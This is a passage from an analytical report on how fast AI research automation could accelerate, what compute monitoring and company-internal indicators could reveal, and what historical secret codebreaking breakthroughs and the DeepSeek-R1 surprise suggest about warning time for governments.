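Here c is a constant, λ measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the developer run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

**growth rate of A = g × A^(λ − β)**

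where A starts at 1 and g is the initial growth rate. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can make up for, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

In this model the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line, which leads to a simple formula for the time until the pace is k times the initial rate:

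**time = (1 − 1/k) / ((λ − β) × g)**

A measures efficiency, so the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers the model something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

### A tenfold pace in about 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that A first doubles in 4.5 months, in line with recent software progress, and calculate that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

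The formula also gives 17 months if g is set so that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time at the initial rate, before any acceleration, the formula gives 15 months. Both results are close to the paper's figure of about a year and a half from full automation.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the 17-month version, the pace takes nine and a half months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times the initial rate. An observer who waited for clear evidence of a doubling would have used more than half of the 17 months. The method that Ho and colleagues tested on benchmark scores took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling, which would leave about five months before the pace reached the tenfold mark.

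The model predicts infinitely fast progress two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Real progress must slow as it approaches computational and physical limits, so the model is least reliable at the fastest speeds.

### How far to trust the 17 months

It is quite possible that r is below 1. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38, and only the third is entirely above it, from 1.07 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues explain that the estimates could be too high because developers were rapidly adding compute during the period they cover, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from the extra chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pre-training.

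The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a correct value of r does not determine it. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as much, so an average estimate of 1.40 is surprisingly high. If λ were 1 and β fell in proportion, r would stay the same, but reaching a tenfold pace would take 23 months. With a λ of 0.6, it would take 37 months.

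The starting pace has an even larger effect. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would probably speed up progress at once, but Chan and colleagues assume that progress at the moment of full automation is no faster than it is today. The table keeps their values of λ and β and varies only the starting pace.

| Pace at full automation | First doubling of A | Time until the pace is ten times as fast as at the start | Time until the pace is ten times today's |
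|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4.5 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Twice today's | 2.3 months | 8.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 times today's | 5 weeks | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 8 times today's | 17 days | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 32 times today's | 4 days | 16 days | Already passed |

A government that expected 17 months of lead time would therefore have far less if full automation brought a large jump. Some of that jump would probably come earlier, as AI systems took over more of the work, which would give an observer with the right information more time. The lead time could also be longer than 17 months with a lower λ, or shorter with a faster start.

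### Can labour replace experiments?

The basic model leaves out experimental compute. This matters little if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But if every new idea needs a large test, a hundred times as many researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* expresses this as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in research. If K is research compute and γ is the weight given to it, then:

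**research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and that a developer gets 100 times as much labour but no new chips. The effect on its research effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Research effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, just under twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

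This difference largely determines whether a software-driven explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r above 1, as in the basic model. If σ is below 1, the number of chips limits research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. According to the paper, this is fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

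To estimate σ, the paper uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, which made experiments near the frontier more expensive. When the paper measures compute by the number of such experiments a company could afford, the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

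Both figures are uncertain. The companies' research compute was unknown, so the paper assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed. The paper acknowledges that its near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later Epoch AI analysis, Josh You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), puts only about a tenth of that year's research compute in final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. The higher figure falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line, if the price of compute is calculated differently.

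If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, a long acceleration might still be possible before limited compute eventually stopped it. With an elasticity of 0.89 and equal weights, research effort could rise about 325-fold before reaching the ceiling.

Compute monitoring would work best when experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, which is also when a software-driven explosion is least likely. A rival that wanted to accelerate would then have to add chips, and outsiders could watch it do so. If AI labour can replace experiments, the rival could accelerate using data centres that outsiders have already counted.

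### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training models on their own successful attempts can make up for some of the shortage where results are easy to check. Results are easy to check in much of AI research, because an AI system can change a program and measure the effect. Data could remain a constraint in biology and other fields that depend on slower or more expensive tests.

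A task that resists automation can stall progress even when AI speeds up the rest of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half of the compute, making the one AI can improve ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 per cent, and even a perfect version could not reduce it below 50 per cent. The paper calls this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

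Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, concentrated in tasks that are easy to check, such as software development and mathematics. That would limit the effect on the wider economy, but it would be less reassuring to a government worried about cyberattacks, because these also depend heavily on skill with software.

Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough. But that work includes automated research on hardware as well as software, and there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

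### The time it takes to go round the loop

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, the quality of algorithms would double roughly every two weeks, or about six times during a three-month run. A developer could respond by training for less time or by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. It is unclear how far developers could take either approach.

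Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. He shows that capability can rise towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. This could not happen if each generation took three months, no matter how large the improvements became. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

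He also finds a pattern of growth that the standard equation leaves out. If the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, progress is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose one rival follows the standard equation and another follows Ord's, both starting with the pace and acceleration used in the 17-month calculation. After six months, the first is progressing 1.5 times as fast as at the start and the second 1.4 times as fast. The first reaches ten times its initial pace after 17 months, and the second after 44. An observer with only rough measurements could not tell the two apart early on, and so could not say how much lead time remained.

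A fixed generation time may not help a government much if each generation brings a large jump. Ord warns that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. They would also widen the gap between competitors. At ten times today's pace, a country three months behind the leader would trail by what is now two and a half years of progress.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the notes to an interview Wiblin recorded with him in July 2026.

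### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds an immediate jump in speed and an upper limit to how good software can get. It starts when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The developer's compute then stays constant. The simulations draw their main assumptions at random from these ranges:

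| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In the simulations, unlike in the basic model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so progress accelerates at first but eventually slows. The simulations also use an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1, which falls between the two estimates from the company data.

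The developer makes at least three years of AI progress within one year in about 60 per cent of the simulations, and at least ten years of progress in about 20 per cent. It makes three years of progress within four months in about 40 per cent, and ten years of progress in about 10 per cent. These are years of total progress at the recent rate. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to compute, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

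The median r of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Forethought started from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. It raised that to about 4 to allow for smarter models and for improvements after pre-training, then lowered it in three steps to account for limited experimental compute, a fixed scale of hardware and returns that worsen over time. Without the increase for improvements after pre-training, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would typically slow after the initial jump.

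But progress could still come as a surprise even if r is not above 1. An eightfold speed-up in software amounts to about four times the recent pace of AI progress overall, so a developer that sustained it without accelerating further would make three years of progress in nine months. The initial speed-up is therefore at least as important to a government as whether progress keeps accelerating. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole process twice as fast. Estimates of the initial speed-up vary widely. Researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up on average when they were asked directly, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of the gain separately. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements before this speed-up begins.

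Forethought also ran a version in which training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the software gains. This changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, though that version also used more optimistic assumptions. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact figures. The simulations are stronger evidence that several years of progress within months is plausible than that the probability is 40 per cent.

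### Has the acceleration begun?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this without assuming full automation. They ask whether improvements in AI already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

**returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1**

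They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the single scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark results. The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, counting a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency as one unit of algorithmic progress. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

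The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point.

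The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. At Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold a year, it drops to about 7 per cent, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. The calculation is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, and it is little help in estimating how far away one is.

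Companies' own figures show that automation is advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

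Neither figure measures the pace of AI progress. If the 26 per cent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. Progress might speed up by less than that, since staff could still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better algorithms.

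OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been below 1 per cent at the start, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what developers spend on inference for research, so it is hard to tell whether the share is now large or still small. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

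Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close with newer systems. They cite extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, when the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithmic gains, would triple by 2029, and experienced generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent.

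### Signs that only the companies can see

Developers use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. The most useful signs of an acceleration are in a company's own records. The table lists indicators proposed by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, along with Ord's generation time, and compares them with what an outsider might see.

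| Sign inside the company | What it would reveal | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research contributions made by AI | How much of the work is automated | Occasional company statements |
| Rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Whether progress is accelerating | Benchmark scores of released models |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | Whether AI labour is replacing people or waiting for chips | Total data centre capacity, job advertisements |
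| Time between internal generations of models | How quickly the feedback loop turns | Release dates |

A company could compare these records to judge whether automation was speeding up its research. If AI systems were doing more of the work but efficiency was improving no faster, compute or some other bottleneck would probably be limiting progress. Faster improvement with flat experimental compute would be much stronger evidence of a software-driven acceleration. Either pattern could occur without changing the data centre's load.

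Even companies may not know all of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test how well AI labour replaces experiments by giving research teams different amounts of each, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Some companies publish a few of these indicators voluntarily, but the reports are incomplete and differ between companies. Chan and colleagues find that existing laws either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Better laws would not apply to a secret programme in a rival state, and a government would need a source inside the programme to learn about it.

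The alternative is to wait for a public model and infer the pace of research from its scores. In the case where full automation starts at eight times today's pace, the pace would rise another tenfold within nine weeks. If the developer released a model three months after training it, outsiders would see the first result of full automation only after that rise was over.

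## What secret advances in codebreaking show

Governments have sometimes hidden technical breakthroughs from their rivals for years, and the best-documented examples come from codebreaking. A few people find a way to read a rival's cipher, and their government learns the rival's plans while the rival keeps using the cipher. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, by James Ellis, explains that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptographers get the most from their work by keeping it from adversaries. Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that protected government communications.

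A secret advance can leave two kinds of evidence. Finding the method can leave traces of discovery, such as unusual hiring or large experiments, and using it can leave traces of exploitation, such as new machinery or an enemy who keeps turning up in the right place.

### Breaking Enigma

The German armed forces began adopting the Enigma cipher machine in 1926. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and three rotating wheels, called rotors, and lit up a different letter. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the machine could in theory encipher a message in 3 × 10¹¹⁴ ways, so the Germans had some reason to think it unbreakable.

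In the autumn of 1932, Poland's Cipher Bureau assigned the German Enigma cipher to Marian Rejewski, one of three mathematics graduates it had just hired. German operators chose three letters as the starting position for each message and sent them twice in enciphered form. Rejewski describes in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* how he used this repetition. With about 60 messages from the same day, he could link the first letter of each message to the fourth, the second to the fifth and the third to the sixth, which produced chains of letters with a regular structure. He then guessed that some operators would choose settings such as "aaa", which let him work out the rest. He also wrote equations to find the wiring of the rotors, but they had too many unknowns to solve until his superiors gave him documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official.

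Polish codebreakers worked out the wiring of the German Enigma machine in 1932, using mathematics, intercepted messages and documents from a spy. A German agent looking for unusual machinery in Warsaw that year would have found almost nothing.

Reading messages every day took more equipment. The rotors had 17,576 possible positions, and Rejewski designed a machine to search them, the bomba, which was equivalent to six linked Enigmas. With these machines and stacks of perforated sheets, the Poles found solutions in two hours or less until the Germans added two rotors to the set operators chose from. The same method would then have needed the equivalent of 60 linked Enigmas, which Poland could not afford. In July 1939 the Poles showed their work to the British and the French, who until then had not known that the documents they supplied had led to a solution.

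Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a British successor, the bombe, which tested settings against a guess at part of the message. Each machine weighed a ton, and the first ones in regular use arrived at the codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, in August 1940. Jackson's *Bombe Numbers* counts 211 British and 145 American machines. The US Navy spent about $4.6 million on 103 units, or roughly $45,000 each, according to Dayton Codebreakers' *Meader/Postwar Report, pages 13-20*. Thousands of people worked on interception, decipherment and interpretation, as the American Mathematical Society's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* notes, but a tiny group made the first break.

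### How Germany explained away the signs

Germany had proof of the Polish success within weeks of invading. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a secret American history that the NSA declassified in 2007, recounts that German cryptanalysts captured Polish papers in late 1939 that contained decrypts of German messages. They also learned that two mathematics students from Poznań had been earning exceptionally large salaries, a clear sign of a discovery. But the officers the Germans interrogated did not know how the method worked, and the Germans never questioned the young mathematicians who did.

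German specialists re-examined the Enigma machine and correctly identified the repeated starting position as a weakness. They reasoned that an attack would require either a special machine or a long operation on punched-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had carried out "so great a task". They changed the procedure, used more plugboard cables and dropped the matter. The attack did need machinery, but Poland had built it. Someone who counts a rival's chips and concludes that the rival has too few to achieve a capability could make a similar mistake if the rival needs less compute than expected.

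Signs that the Allies were using decrypted messages appeared later. Between 3 and 11 August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every planned rendezvous of German submarines. In the same month, a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading the submarines' orders. A prisoner in North Africa had told his interrogators about a large British and American collection of punched-card machines, but nobody followed it up. The German navy blamed radar and treason instead. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* finds that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take fairly obvious signs seriously.

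The Allies also worked to make the signs of their codebreaking ambiguous. Commanders could act on a decrypt only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement, could explain how they knew. They missed some opportunities as a result, but most of their successes could be explained by something other than codebreaking.

Historians differ on how completely this fooled the Germans. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, describes repeated German inquiries that concluded Enigma was secure, and a former head of German naval signals intelligence who still believed so in 1970. Meyer argues from captured papers that German officers suspected much more than they later admitted. In late 1942, for instance, the air force's chief signal officer banned sending operational orders by radio. Both accounts can be true if the Germans suspected a leak but looked for a traitor who was giving away the keys.

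*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) finds that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers, but in six organisations that rarely cooperated. Wilhelm Fenner, who ran codebreaking for the armed forces' high command, never saw the captured Polish papers because an army officer on bad terms with him kept them. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant needed only a few months to show that 50 letters of known text were enough to break the key, and the navy ordered new rotors, but too late.

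The Poles could break Enigma nearly seven years before Germany had its first reliable signal that they could. Germany was still using Enigma when the war ended, about five and a half years after that signal. The warning margin was therefore worse than minus 12 years, even though Germany had the proof for almost the whole war.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Supplying armed forces with enough keys was a constant problem, and experts thought it unavoidable. Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the receiver of a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the two parties have shared no secret beforehand. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether written messages could be protected in a similar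 way, and within minutes he proved that it was possible in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973:

1. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends their product, N, openly.
2. The sender turns the message, written as a number M, into C = Mᴺ mod N, the remainder when Mᴺ is divided by N.
3. The recipient uses P and Q to recover M from C. An eavesdropper who knows only N would have to find its prime factors, which is impractical if the primes are large enough.

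With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Anyone can check this by hand, and nothing in Ellis's account suggests that the discovery required any machinery. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, added two more schemes.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had therefore been about six years ahead with the idea and more than three years with a practical version. It disclosed this only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

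The rediscovery ended GCHQ's lead, but outsiders learned nothing about GCHQ from it. If two AI developers found the same method independently, the first developer's lead could likewise end before anyone knew it had existed.

It is unclear how much Britain gained from the lead, because Ellis deliberately leaves out any applications. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ missed digital signatures and did not see its invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with the armed forces' difficulties in managing keys. But Ellis does not mention signatures, which suggests that a small closed group can make a discovery and miss one of its main uses.

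### Differential cryptanalysis

An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and it became the American civilian standard in 1977. It scrambles data in 16 rounds using substitution tables called S-boxes. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker compares the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Some differences in the output are more common than others, which reveals parts of the key.

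*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) introduced the method to the public. The method could break eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version with up to 15 rounds in fewer operations than the 2⁵⁶ needed to try every key. The full cipher was much more resistant. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, its S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random ones would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had already known about the method.

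Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he told them his team knew of the method in 1974. In 1994 he published some of the design criteria in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, where he writes that breaking the full cipher would require more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text chosen by the attacker. The victim's equipment would take about 32 years to encipher that much at a million bytes a second.

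The secret had lasted 16 years. For most of that time, its main trace was the published S-boxes. Some outsiders found them suspicious but feared a hidden weakness, and only people who knew the technique could recognise that the S-boxes protected against it.

The journalist Steven Levy says that the NSA asked IBM to keep the method secret. Coppersmith has explained that it was a powerful tool against many ciphers and that publishing it might have harmed national security. The public record does not show whether the NSA used it against foreign ciphers, or how much computing IBM needed to discover it. Using the method against a weak enough cipher would have needed little hardware.

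### The forged signature in Flame

The algorithm MD5 reduces any file to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers only the fingerprint, so an attacker who can create a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint can have the harmless one signed and copy its signature to the malicious one. Researchers call this a collision attack.

In May 2012, investigators found an espionage program called Flame on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft security update with a forged signature. Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had published a collision attack on MD5 in 2009 and at first assumed that Flame's creators had copied it. CWI (2012) announced that his forensic software had instead revealed a completely new variant, which he said required "world-class cryptanalysis".

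In *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware*, Fillinger and Stevens (2016) reconstructed much of the attack method and proved a lower limit on the computation it required. Nobody has published when Flame's creators discovered the method or how much hardware they used to discover it, so how long it stayed secret is also unknown. It was a smaller secret than the others, because researchers had publicly shown by 2008 that MD5 was unsafe.

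Flame's creators exposed their method by using it, because the program carried the forged signature to the machines it infected. Network Computing quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who thought the attack pointed to a large state but would have expected an intelligence agency to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique.

### Hardware for discovery and for exploitation

The four cases differ most in how much machinery it took to use the discovery.

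| Case | Machinery for discovery | Machinery for exploitation | How long the secret held | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | Almost none | Over 350 bombes by the end of the war | Nearly 7 years before Germany had proof; about 40 before official disclosure | Captured papers in 1939; British disclosure in 1974 |
| Public-key cryptography | None known | Unknown | About 6 years before rediscovery; 27 before disclosure | GCHQ's decision to publish |
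| Differential cryptanalysis | Unknown | A personal computer for weak ciphers | 16 years | Rediscovery, then Coppersmith's confirmation |
| Flame | Unknown | Unknown, but with a proven minimum | Unknown | Use of the method in the malware |

In none of these cases did an outsider uncover the secret by noticing machinery. Germany came closest, with the prisoner's report about punched-card machines.

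An attack can also need a lot of hardware even when its method is public. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the 2015 paper that introduced the Logjam attack, examines the method Diffie and Hellman published for agreeing on a key. Their method uses a large prime number, and many servers share the same one. An attacker can do most of the work for a given prime in advance and reuse it for every connection that relies on that prime. For a 512-bit prime, the preparation took a week, and each key after that took about a minute. At that rate, breaking 10,000 keys takes about two weeks in total, or two minutes each.

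The researchers estimated that a state could plausibly do the same for 1024-bit primes, which millions of servers relied on. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the NSA may have done so, but they do not prove it. An agency doing this would have to hide a large computation instead of an idea, and a rival would be most likely to notice while the preparation was running.

These examples support part of the case for compute monitoring, since large-scale exploitation often required hardware even when discovery did not. But an AI developer with a better method could use it on chips that are already installed, whereas Britain had to build its bombes, and at first each one took six weeks. Exploiting a breakthrough in AI might therefore leave very few traces, even though exploitation was the stage that left the most in the Enigma case.

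### How well the comparison fits AI

Codebreakers have a strong reason to hide what they can do, because they lose their advantage if the victim finds out and changes the cipher. After the German navy added a fourth rotor to its submarines' cipher machines in February 1942, Bletchley Park could not read the submarines' messages again until December. Most AI capabilities keep their value when others know about them, and companies earn money by selling them, so a commercial breakthrough would probably become visible within months. One exception is an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's networks. It is worth more if the rival doesn't know which flaws to patch, so its owner would have as much reason for secrecy as Bletchley Park did.

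Codebreakers can also tell at once when they have succeeded, because gibberish turns into readable text. Rejewski confirmed his guess about "aaa" when other settings came out as "bbb" and "ccc". AI researchers usually see a partial improvement and may need large experiments to learn whether it holds in frontier models. Those experiments involve more people and equipment, so there is more to notice or leak. But an outsider would find success harder to recognise. A captured decrypt proved that Poland had read Enigma, while a leaked score from an AI laboratory might reflect a better algorithm, more computation or a better harness.

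A surprise advance in AI would be harder to counter than one in codebreaking because AI can be used for so many tasks. Germany could have shut out the Allies by replacing one type of machine, but no single change would protect a government from a rival that was suddenly better at software, weapons design and planning. The rival would leave traces in many places if it used its system widely, but if it used the system on only a few problems, observers would have to search many more places than the Germans had to.

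Ellis describes professional cryptographers as working in closed communities. AI researchers move between competing companies and take ideas with them, which is probably the strongest reason to expect secrets to be kept for less time in AI. But IBM was also a company, and its team kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years, apparently at the government's request. A company with thousands of researchers and a product to launch would find this much harder, because few people knew of IBM's method and IBM did not need to sell it.

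Most of the differences that make surprise less likely depend on how companies do business. A state could remove them by putting a small team in a closed laboratory and releasing nothing, as GCHQ did. It would give up revenue and perhaps some talent, but it could still use the general-purpose chips that make exploitation easier to hide.

### The cases nobody knows about

These four cases cannot establish how long secrets usually last, because historians can study only the secrets that came out, and the best-kept ones would be missing. Schneier writes that the public still does not know whether the NSA invented public-key cryptography before learning of it from others. When Coppersmith disclosed what IBM had known, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then. Coppersmith stayed silent, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. His silence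 does not show whether he had found one.

Failed projects are also missing from the historical record. Suppose that governments ran 20 secret projects, five succeeded, and one of those five is still secret. Historians would know of four successes and perhaps no failures, although only a quarter of the projects worked. The hidden success would lead them to underestimate how long secrets last, and the missing failures would lead them to overestimate how easy secret breakthroughs are to achieve. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different estimates.

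Defeat also affects what evidence survives. Much of what historians know about German codebreaking comes from prisoners and papers that British and American teams seized in 1945, and from the hundreds of reports those teams wrote. Weierud and Zabell use this material to identify Wolfgang Franz, a mathematician who broke a US State Department cipher. The victors could choose what to release and when. If a government used a secret AI method successfully and never lost control of its records, outsiders might learn of it only decades later, or not at all.

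## How recent AI surprises compared with the visible compute

Unlike codebreakers, AI companies usually announce their successes, often within weeks, which makes it possible to work out what an observer of chips and data centres would have known before recent surprises. A secret state programme would probably leave less evidence than the four cases here, which all involve companies that wanted attention.

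### DeepSeek-R1: the right delay, the wrong country

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, its staff briefed senior American officials, including some from the National Security Council. According to The Washington Times (2025), they said OpenAI was probably four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek released R1 five months later. OpenAI had estimated its lead correctly but had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence services, called it a jarring moment for her company, its competitors and the government.

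Satellites would have been little help in detecting the training behind R1. DeepSeek built R1 on its model V3. The V3 technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on that cluster. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have drawn about 2.5 MW, a quarter of the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. The press often repeated that figure as the price of R1, but it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, its staff and the additional training that turned V3 into a reasoning model.

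Sales records might also have misled an observer. According to The Cipher Brief, the House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project listed the addresses and capacities of 207 Chinese AI data centres. With such a list a year earlier, officials would have known where a Chinese company could train a model, but not that one had worked out how to reproduce OpenAI's method.

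The best evidence that R1 was coming was public. DeepSeek published its V3 report less than four weeks before R1, and earlier papers had described much of the model design and the training method. In November 2024, DeepSeek also let people try a preview of its reasoning model. Someone who read the papers and tried the preview would have had about two months' notice, which helps to explain why Langan Riekhof and Lin found that most AI researchers were not shocked.

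Experts disagreed about whether DeepSeek's algorithmic progress was faster than usual. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in costs. He was also defending export controls, which many people thought R1 had discredited.

The answer depends heavily on which older model one compares with V3, whose training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

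- Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and performed no better overall. That implies a fall in required compute of about 350 times a year.
- OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That implies a fall of about three times a year.

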